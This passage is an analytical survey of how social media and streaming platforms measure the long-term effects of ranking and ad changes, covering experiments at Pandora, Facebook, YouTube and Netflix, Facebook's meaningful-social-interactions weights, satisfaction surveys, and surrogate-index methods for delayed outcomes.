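Early in the experiment, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening time by about 0.02%. By the end, the same increase reduced it by 0.07%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to approach its full size, so a test of a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three.

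The estimated loss of listening tripled between the early and final estimates, but the effect never changed sign and remained too small to overturn the decision. The group with the most ads got 38% more per hour than the control group. After accounting for lost listening, it would have heard about 37% more ads in total by the early estimate and about 34% more by the final one. Google's case was different because its users could keep using the service but stop clicking on ads, which lowered the value of every ad they saw.

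Facebook users were also rather insensitive to ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension on their computers. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid 82% of the ads that one group would have seen, but the group's time on Facebook rose by only 6% over the next six weeks. The extension kept hiding ads for about 13 more weeks, and the effect on a combined index of activity stayed small and stable.

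For another group, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. These users clicked on far fewer ads, and in the long run their time on Facebook fell by 13%. Ad quality mattered, as in Google's studies, and it affected time on the site more than the number of ads did.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes an experiment in which Spotify gave users personalized podcast recommendations. The effects on listening were large during the experiment, but they shrank quickly after it ended in 2019, and some disappeared. Spotify's follow-up, which worked much like a post-period, showed that users had not formed lasting new habits from the recommendations.

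### Chronological feeds

The short-term gains from ranking by predicted engagement, the choice that shaped social media most, have not reversed in any published long test. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms keep some users on nearly chronological feeds, and that these users spend much less time on the site and are less likely to keep coming back. The differences last for months or years.

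In the best-known public test, researchers gave chronological feeds to consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. Over three months, these users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that the chronological feeds in the 2020 test also showed users more political and more untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. According to Cunningham and colleagues, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

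These tests count against the idea that platforms chose engagement ranking only because they could not see its long-run harm. If it drove people away after a year or two, Twitter's comparison should have shown signs of that. But the usual feeds in these tests ranked posts by much more than engagement, including quality terms of the kind that Facebook removed for its test group. The results are therefore consistent. A ranked feed keeps more people than a chronological one, and it keeps more of them when it has more quality terms. Cunningham draws the same conclusion from the platforms' experience. Delay seems to have hidden the harm from particular kinds of content, such as clickbait, rather than any harm from ranking itself.

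### Are the published reversals typical?

Nobody outside the companies knows how many long experiments they have run. These four reversals could come from ten experiments or a thousand, so they are weak evidence of how often reversals happen.

Companies also have reasons to publish this kind of result. In three of the four cases, the company did something good for users, lost a little at first and gained in the end. Companies like to tell such stories, and the surprising outcome helps a paper or blog post find readers. A company that profited from annoying its users for a year has much less reason to publish. The Facebook group with fewer quality terms is a partial exception, because its results became public through internal documents and a journalist's book, but journalists also select what they report and seldom include dull results.

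Selection also happens inside companies. A team usually drops a change that does badly in its first two weeks, so nobody learns whether it would have recovered. Reversals like the notification one could therefore be more common than anyone knows.

Chance might explain some of these reversals. If a change has no effect, two independent measurements of it will have opposite signs half the time, but both will be statistically significant in opposite directions only about once in 800 times at the usual 5% level. The precision of the measurements therefore matters, and the accounts of the YouTube and Facebook results give no margins of error. A difference of 0.4% or 0.5% can be reliable if it comes from many millions of users, but with a few thousand it can be just noise.

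Better evidence would come from experiments that researchers commit to publishing before they know the result. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues registered their study in advance and found no reversal. Of the four, the Google studies come closest to this standard, because the researchers tracked ten changes with one method and found the same gradual learning in all of them. Given those results, it is fairly safe to believe that slow effects are common where people learn from what a platform shows them. It is much less clear how often these effects are large enough to change a decision.

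### More usage, or better for users?

The reversals mostly concern usage or revenue. If the outcome of interest is whether people are glad they spent the time, even a two-year usage figure is a proxy.

Cunningham writes that clickbait and spam tend to drive people away, but that nudity, hate speech and partisan posts often keep them coming back. A longer experiment would therefore make clickbait look worse and hate speech look better. Ranking changes have rarely moved broad measures of satisfaction or well-being enough for experiments to detect.

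One long experiment tried to measure value to users directly. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group of users, who enter the group when they open their accounts and made up 0.5% of all users in 2022. In spring 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, both from this group and from users who saw the usual ads. They offered each person a random sum, from $5 to $100 in the United States, to stop using Facebook for a month. Respondents knew the offer might be real, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

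The median person without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median person with ads wanted $31.04. The difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of $3.06 due to ads to a gain of $1.25. However, people with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. An analyst who measured value by time spent would have concluded that ads noticeably harm users, but the valuations showed no clear sign of harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that hiding ads increased time on Facebook but didn't change how much people wanted to be paid to give it up.

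The nine-year experiment's survey reached only people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away for good. The price someone demands for giving up an app also doesn't quite measure how glad they are to have it. A person who finds Facebook hard to put down, or who would lose touch with friends by leaving, might ask for a lot of money and still regret the hours spent there.

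## Satisfaction surveys and meaningful interactions, 2015 to 2022

Viewing records do not show whether people enjoyed or regretted the time they spent watching, so platforms began to ask them. Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors, told Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that a click does not show what a person thought of an article after reading it. Surveys reach few users, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered.

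In 2018, Facebook asked people which kinds of interaction they found meaningful, assigned each kind points, and rearranged its feed to produce more of those interactions.

### Valued watch time

To measure valued watch time, YouTube asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. It then asks why if they gave one, two, four or five stars. Only videos with four or five stars count as valued watch time.

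Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model on the available answers to predict how everyone else would have rated what they watched. It checks the model's predictions against answers left out of the training data.

Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that a viewer would rate a 30-minute compilation of random clips four stars or more, and an 80% chance for a 15-minute cooking lesson. If YouTube multiplied watch time by that chance, the compilation would score 9 valued minutes and the lesson 12. By watch time alone, the compilation would score twice as high as the lesson.

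The cutoff discards some information. An hour spent watching a three-star video counts for nothing, and a video that people find outstanding counts no more than one they find good.

### Predicted satisfaction in the ranking

YouTube ranks videos by engagement as well as satisfaction. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a model that chooses which videos to suggest to someone already watching one. For each candidate, it predicts engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings.

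A single neural network makes all of these predictions. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks have little in common, so the engineers divided part of the network into several "experts" and gave each prediction its own mixture of them. The system then multiplies the predictions together, using weights the engineers tuned by hand for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction.

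These weights matter a great deal when the two conflict. One way to write such a product is

score = (predicted minutes)^a × (predicted stars)^b.

Suppose a video's score is minutes^a × stars^b, where both minutes and stars are predictions. One video is predicted to get 20 minutes and 3 stars, and another 12 minutes and 4.5 stars. If a and b are both 1, the first ranks higher, 60 to 54. If a stays at 1 and b is 2, the second ranks higher, 243 to 180. The order changes when b is about 1.26. Survey answers can't determine whether b should be above or below that number, so the engineers have to decide how many minutes a star is worth.

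In live tests, the version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with a smaller, conventional network. A conventional network as large as the eight-expert version raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%, so more than half of the gain in ratings came from size. The tests show that better predictions can improve both measures at once. They don't show what happens to engagement if a company gives satisfaction more weight, and their measure of satisfaction was the survey ratings themselves.

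### How good are the predictions?

One platform at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues reported that its predictions typically have a correlation of around 0.2 with people's actual survey answers, though it could do better in certain cases. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the video with the higher predicted answer in a pair will get the higher actual answer only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

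Weak predictions can still improve a feed because the platform chooses from many items. If it picks the video with the highest prediction out of 100, the actual survey answer for that video will be half a standard deviation above average. With perfect predictions, it would be 2.5 standard deviations above.

Some of the error may come from inconsistent survey answers. A person might give the same video four stars on Monday and three on Thursday, and no model could predict that. But several platforms also found that the same model performed differently for different subjects, such as cats and politics, and for different users, which inconsistent answers don't obviously explain.

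Answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants often got significantly different results from asking "Does this post make you angry?" than from asking whether the post would make people angry. Results also differed between asking whether someone likes a post and asking whether it is "good for the world". Facebook used the second question in 2020, and former employees have said that the company chose it because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook already knew what it wanted to demote and used the survey as a more acceptable reason.

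People rarely answer below four on five-point scales. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Facebook asking whether a post was "worth your time", which is such a low bar that the answers do little to separate posts that were somewhat worth it from posts that were very much worth it. If 90% of star ratings were four or five, valued watch time would differ little from watch time. One YouTube survey dealt with this by making four of its five options favorable, from "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

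The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024) reports large differences in users' willingness to submit a survey and corrects for them by giving more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 keen respondents, of whom 20% answer, and 1,000 reluctant ones, of whom 5% answer. If 80% of the keen group and 40% of the reluctant group are satisfied, then 60% of all those surveyed are satisfied. But the platform receives 250 answers, of which 160 from the keen group and 20 from the reluctant group report satisfaction, for a rate of 72%. Counting each answer from the keen group 5 times and each from the reluctant group 20 times brings the rate back to 60%. The correction works only if the platform can predict who will answer, and if the people in each group who don't answer feel the same as those who do.

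Surveys have still improved some feeds. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicting whether users would say they were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### A survey is another fast proxy

Even a platform that knew exactly how every viewer would answer a satisfaction survey would know only what they thought just after watching. A viewer may be delighted by a persuasive video about an investment and lose money on that investment a year later. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains a recommender on answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" and describes those answers as a measure of the immediate experience.

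A survey answered minutes after viewing is therefore another fast proxy, and a model's prediction of the answer is a proxy for that proxy. YouTube's held-out ratings test only whether the model predicts survey answers accurately, not whether those answers match the eventual outcome. To test that, the company would have to ask the same people again months later or compare their answers with their later behavior.

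Several platforms told the workshop that predictions from at least one of their survey models correlated with retention over the long term, but that predictions from others did not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the relationship.

Goodrow wrote in his 2021 post that someone may report being very satisfied with videos that claim the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend them. For news and scientific subjects, YouTube therefore overrides satisfaction with judgments of quality.

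Human evaluators around the world rate the authority of YouTube videos. They follow published guidelines and consider, for instance, the speaker's reputation and the expertise that the subject requires. Doctors and other experts help evaluate medical videos. A high authority score raises a video's rank in news and information. The evaluators also judge whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and YouTube demotes any that it classifies as "borderline", meaning close to breaking its rules. As with the surveys, a model trained on the evaluators' decisions is applied to every video on the site.

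YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. It reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to then fell by 70%. Goodrow wrote that only a very small portion of viewers surveyed found these videos satisfying, which would explain how fans can rate them highly while everyone else has little interest in them.

YouTube would have needed these evaluators even if it had waited longer for viewers' feedback. A person who believes the Earth is flat may be just as pleased with the video ten years later. YouTube is judging the video by its accuracy rather than the viewer's satisfaction, partly for the sake of other people.

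### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and they continued to write fewer posts of their own. The company feared that users would eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that a data scientist later wrote that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professional content had crowded out posts from friends.

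Facebook publicly discussed well-being in *Hard Questions* (2017), a December post that linked health and happiness to the strength of a person's relationships. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would encourage interaction with friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The new objective was "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

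Employees had just over a month to choose the weights. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz based on internal documents, lists those Facebook settled on for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give different points for event replies but agree on the rest.

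The weights came partly from a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The main finding was that whom people interacted with mattered more than how they interacted. Facebook also estimated how many more posts people would write if they got more feedback, using experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments. The weights therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what would keep them posting. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the document did not mention asking people about the content of the posts and comments.

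Suppose a friend's holiday photo gets 40 likes and four long comments from friends, and a news article gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 30 long comments from strangers. If interactions between friends count in full and those between strangers are multiplied by 0.3, the photo scores 40 + 4 × 30 = 160 points and the article still scores 0.3 × (10 + 20 × 5 + 30 × 30) = 303. A long comment counts for 30 points before any discount, whether the commenter is congratulating someone or insulting them.

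### Publishers and parties turn negative

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. If all those comments were long enough to count as significant, Facebook's ranking gave them the same weight as 480,000 likes.

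Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and its traffic had fallen. But Facebook's researchers found something similar in their own data that November. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and the researchers found the same pattern when they looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites. The memo warned that some publishers would take advantage of this at their readers' expense.

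Political parties made the same complaint. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and parties have an incentive to blame an algorithm for their attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise came during the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, which would have made people angrier however Facebook ranked posts.

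The best evidence on anger concerns the weight Facebook gave to reaction emoji. Since 2017, before MSI, it had counted each reaction as five likes, on the theory that a reaction takes more effort and so signals a stronger impression. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that by 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found angry reactions to be much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news, toxic posts and false health claims. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to press "angry" on posts they disliked, although doing so could cause Facebook to show them more such posts.

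Facebook reduced the value of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, and set it to zero that September. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing and violent content, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these effects, but it is plausible that activity did not change. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five times the value of a like, angry reactions would have added only about 3% to the points from likes. Removing them would have barely changed the ranking of most posts, though the few that provoked a lot of anger would have lost a large part of their score.

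Large scores also weakened Facebook's other protections. The average post scored a few hundred, but a small number reached a billion because the formula had no upper limit. Facebook usually penalized a harmful post by halving its score, which would have left a billion-point post with 500 million points, still at the top of the feed.

### Removing weights from political posts

Researchers at Facebook traced part of the problem to a ranking term called downstream MSI, which favored posts that people were likely to comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that reducing this term for political and health posts would also reduce false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

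Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these fixes, then proposed applying it more widely. Hagey and Horwitz quote her account of Zuckerberg's answer: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI had begun as a stand-in for the value of people's interactions, but Facebook was now using it to judge a correction to MSI itself. A fix that removed angry comments would have looked like a loss, because those comments counted as meaningful interactions.

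In 2021 Facebook went further for political posts and removed all weight from predicted comments and shares, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Two other platforms at their workshop also ranked political and health posts differently from the rest. Users seem to want this. In a 2022 survey experiment on Twitter, people's desire to see more tweets like the ones on their timelines was 0.18 standard deviations lower if the tweets were political.

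Facebook disputed much of the criticism. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account, and that the company had run three tests before launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions in society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, accepted that people will exploit any optimization and said this was why Facebook had a team to find and limit such problems. In March 2021 Nick Clegg, then in charge of the company's public affairs, had gone further, saying that its systems "are not designed to reward provocative content", according to The Independent.

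Clegg may well have been right about Facebook's intention. It designed MSI to reward conversation, but people who wanted attention found they could easily start conversations by provoking others.

### Small effects on satisfaction and well-being

MSI initially did well on the company's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But by April 2018 Facebook had already found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it was no longer a good way to increase visits.

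The effects on what people said about Facebook were much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 holdback test, MSI increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If this is a relative increase and 30% of people would have chosen the top answer without MSI, 30.15% chose it with MSI. Results on whether the feed showed people who were important to the user were also barely significant or non-significant, even with large samples, although the change was meant to bring such people closer.

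Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare those with the MSI ranking to a group it had kept on the old ranking for six months. It found no difference in general well-being.

Yet data scientists who surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Both results can be right, because the repeated surveys reflected everything that changed that year, while the holdback only compared viewers with and without the change. If publishers and parties made everyone's feed angrier, the holdback would have missed most of the harm, since it would have reached both groups.

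If Facebook split the 100,000 people evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. Because the result was null, any average effect on viewers was probably not much larger than that. Cunningham and colleagues write that changes to ranking typically move well-being, polarization and other broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A shift of 0.05 would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile.

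Effects this small make the outcomes hard to learn from, even for a company willing to wait. For the same 80% chance of detecting an effect, the number of answers needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.005 | 628,000 |

A major overhaul such as MSI might produce an effect near the top of the table. Changing one weight out of hundreds would have a far smaller effect, and the platform would need hundreds of thousands of survey answers to learn whether that weight should go up or down.

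A small average effect can also hide serious harm to some users. If a change lowered the well-being of one user in 20 by half a standard deviation and did not affect the rest, average well-being would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to many people but may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. They also warn against concluding from these experiments that platforms have no broad effects.

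Questions about specific experiences give clearer results than questions about general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change measurably. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that improving teenagers' general well-being was quite difficult.

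### What YouTube and Meta say they optimize now

YouTube currently tells video makers that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Another of its help pages lists satisfaction surveys among the main signals and says they help the system understand viewers beyond their watch time. But the same page says that home page recommendations rely primarily on watch history. Neither page explains how YouTube measures satisfaction over the long term.

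Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, also says that its feed combines more than 100 prediction models to make the app valuable to people in the long run, not just when they see a post. The models it uses most often include predictions of clicks, shares, viewing time and whether the user will "meaningfully interact" with a post. It less often uses predictions of whether a post will be worth the user's time.

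Meta emphasizes viewers' interests when it recommends Reels, Facebook's short videos. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) quotes the company as saying that an updated algorithm "learns your interests quicker". Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers to rate, from one to five, how well a video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches that Meta's earlier rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, and Meta added the model's predictions to its ranking formula.

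In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reported better retention. However, the survey model predicts what people will say they like partly from the main system's predictions of what they will click and watch.

Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee and another of Cunningham's co-authors, told Hendrix in 2024 that engagement was still the dominant part of ranking. Meta's more recent descriptions are consistent with that. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists significant predictions such as how long someone will watch a reel, whether they will finish it, and whether they will like or hide it. The list includes no prediction of a survey answer, though it is not complete.

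## Methods for learning from delayed outcomes, 2016 to 2026

A platform that wants to know whether a change to its feed will keep people coming back six months from now can wait six months, or it can look at clicks after a week and hope that they predict who returns. Over the past decade, statisticians and engineers have worked on methods meant to be faster than waiting and more reliable than clicks alone. Most use old data to estimate how early behavior relates to a later outcome. Some also correct the estimate as new outcomes arrive.

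### The surrogate index

Doctors testing a cancer drug may not know for years whether it prolongs life, so in the meantime they often measure whether it shrinks tumors. Statisticians call tumor size a surrogate when they use it to estimate the drug's effect on survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome. Drafts had circulated since 2016, and many companies and researchers already use the method.

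It requires two sets of data. One comes from a new experiment and records which version each person got and what they did early on, but not the outcome, because it is too soon. The other comes from people whose outcomes the analyst already knows, and records their early behavior too. From the older data, the analyst estimates the surrogate index,

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average outcome Y among people with early measurements s and background characteristics x. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the new experiment. If chance decided who got which version, the estimated long-run effect is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

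In the simplest case, the index is a weighted sum, with weights estimated from the older data rather than guessed. Suppose each extra visit in the first week is associated with a 1.5-percentage-point higher chance of still using the app after six months, and each hidden post with a 0.5-point lower chance. If a new feed leads people to make 0.4 more visits and hide 0.6 more posts on average, the estimated effect on six-month retention is 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 percentage points.

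The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, people in the experiment with the same background must be equally likely to get the treatment regardless of their prospects, which random assignment ensures. Second, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogates (the surrogacy assumption), so that among people with the same s and x, the treated fare no better or worse than the untreated. Third, people with the same s and x must have the same average outcome in the new experiment as in the older data. The two datasets cannot confirm these assumptions, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

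Athey and colleagues use advertising to illustrate how surrogacy can fail. If earlier ads were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, and clicks predicted purchases well. A clickbait ad gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overpredict sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, since visitors who feel tricked tend to leave quickly.

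Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training program from the 1980s. Researchers had followed its participants for nine years, and in Riverside the program raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them from the first few quarters, using an index fitted to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

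| Quarters of Riverside data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect estimated by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The program's effect faded, so extrapolating from the first six quarters would have given nearly twice the true benefit. The index corrected for this and came within 0.3 points of the nine-year average. But that average includes the first six quarters, which contribute about 2 of its 6.4 points, so the index had to predict only the rest.

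With one quarter of data, the index gave a precise but badly wrong estimate of 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.3. Only the nine-year results showed that one quarter of data was too little and six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several similar programs, so that the next job-training program can choose one from it.

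*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studied how to choose which customers to target, using revenue over 18 months as the outcome. It reports that, with more than a month of data, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. Targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months, without an index, did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

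### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, even when a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. For example, people with ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat, die more often of heart disease. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that regulators approved a drug that reduced these arrhythmias, but later trials linked it to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

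Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes. Could the treatment harm the outcome without acting through the surrogate? Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Could the treatment change the surrogate in some people, while the outcome depends on the surrogate in different people?

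Suppose a platform sends more notifications. In past data, each extra day that someone visits in the first week goes with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of still using the app after six months. The notifications add half a day, so an index based on visits predicts a gain of 2 points. But people with plenty of free time visit more often and are also more likely to stay, which may explain most of the 4 points. If an extra day of visits causes only a 0.5-point increase in retention, the notifications add 0.25 points through visits. If they also annoy people enough to lower retention by 1 point, retention falls by 0.75 points overall. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of this combination of rising engagement and falling retention.

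*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that a change can harm the outcome even if it raises a surrogate that itself improves the outcome on average. Suppose half the users are heavy users who will stay whatever happens, and half are newcomers whose retention rises by 4 percentage points with each extra day they visit. A new feed leads heavy users to visit one day more and newcomers half a day less. The average number of days visited rises by a quarter of a day, but newcomers' retention falls by 2 points and overall retention by 1 point.

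Permanent changes are especially likely to have direct effects. A job-training course ends, but a new ranking formula keeps affecting people after the early measurements, so those measurements can't capture its full effect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) addresses this by using behavior in each period to predict behavior in the next, up to the period of interest. The method works if the relationship between successive periods stays the same over time.

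Newer versions of the index relax other assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is designed for unmeasured traits such as free time, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) checks whether a combination of surrogates stays aligned with the treatment's true effect across a range of possible conditions. But some assumption must remain. Athey and colleagues prove that if an outcome can take any value and the direct effect has no limit, early data cannot rule out any long-run effect.

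### How often early results mislead platforms

The long experiments that reversed the results of short ones don't show how common such reversals are. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a change's long-term effect usually has the same sign as its short-term effect. They also thought that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make more interesting reading.

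Some published evidence supports using short-term results to predict long-term ones. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared results after 14 days with results after 63 days in 200 Netflix tests. Both led to the same launch decision in 95% of cases.

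But *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) also cites a lower figure from the Netflix study, a precision of 79%. If the index favored 100 launches, the 63-day results would support 79 of them. Both figures can be true because most tests don't lead to a launch, so the index can be right most of the time by correctly indicating no launch. A launch that the later results didn't support wasn't necessarily harmful, since its gain may have been too small to confirm.

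The workshop's evidence weakens the idea that slow feedback routinely led platforms to launch the wrong changes, but the concern about content remains. Participants said reversals were more common in content quality and relevance, pricing, and aggressive game monetization. Clickbait is a problem of content quality. Large platforms also run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, so a 1% reversal rate would mean 100 to more than 1,000 misleading results annually. And 63 days may be too short to catch an effect like the one Facebook saw after two years.

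Participants found that a very simple surrogate is often hard to beat. To estimate a change's effect on daily users in six months, a platform takes the effect in the first week, perhaps multiplied by a fixed factor. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate. The factor can be large, because on social media a ranking change's effect on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect starts at zero and the gap to its final size halves every 30 days, it reaches only 15% of its final size after one week and 28% after two.

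An autosurrogate works less well when the outcome is a rare event, such as booking a trip, or when showing more ads raises revenue now but drives people away later. A more elaborate index could help in these cases, but managers lose trust in a number when nobody can explain why it moved. Indices based on ordinary usage data also have a mixed record. In Pandora's 21-month ad experiment, estimates from such data were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

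### Why ranking weights are hard to tune to retention

Judging a finished change is easier than finding the best weights for a ranking formula. X's formula includes about sixty actions, and the company would need at least sixty long experiments that changed them in different ways to learn from experiments alone how much each contributes to retention. It would need many more if the effects were small. Sigerson and colleagues report that many organizations have too few experiments for even a modest index.

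Analysts also get the wrong answer if they plot each past experiment's effect on clicks against its effect on retention and take the slope as the value of a click. If 200 experiments gave both groups exactly the same feed, some treatment groups would by chance contain more heavy users, who click more and are also more likely to stay. Those experiments would appear to raise both clicks and retention, so the plot would show a strong relationship even though no experiment had any effect. In real experiments with small effects, the slope reflects both this false relationship and the true one.

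Analysts can remove the false part of the correlation by randomly splitting each experiment's users in two and comparing the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other. A chance surplus of heavy users in one half doesn't affect the measurement in the other, so only the true relationship is left. Larger experiments also help, but their size is limited because many teams compete for the same users.

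An index learned from one kind of change may fail for another. Sigerson and colleagues warn against using an index from notification experiments to judge ranking changes. They also describe how a team can make an index unreliable by optimizing for it. Suppose past experiments show that changes that raise engagement on day 7 also raise it on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise the day 7 figure without doing whatever kept people engaged in the earlier experiments.

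*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) presents a method that reduces how much a platform has to learn from scarce long-run data. The method makes decisions at several timescales and uses plentiful fast feedback to narrow the options for the slower decisions. For example, a feed might use clicks to learn ten reasonable ranking policies, then use retention to choose among them. Retention data too scarce to estimate the value of a million posts might be enough to choose among ten policies. The method performed well on three tasks involving recommender and conversational systems. But if all ten policies favor clickbait, the platform can only pick the least harmful one.

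A better early signal would also help. Retentive Relevance, a survey measure presented in 2026, asks people whether they intend to come back for similar content, rather than whether they liked what they just saw. Its developers judged it by next-day retention in a 14-day test. Next-day retention is a fairer test than clicks, but someone who returns the next day may still be gone in six months, and may not be glad they returned.

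### Forecasting through a proxy

The online bookshop that Mann and colleagues describe has no outcomes yet for its newest titles, so they split the forecast into two parts:

p(y|x) = Σ g(y|z) h(z|x).

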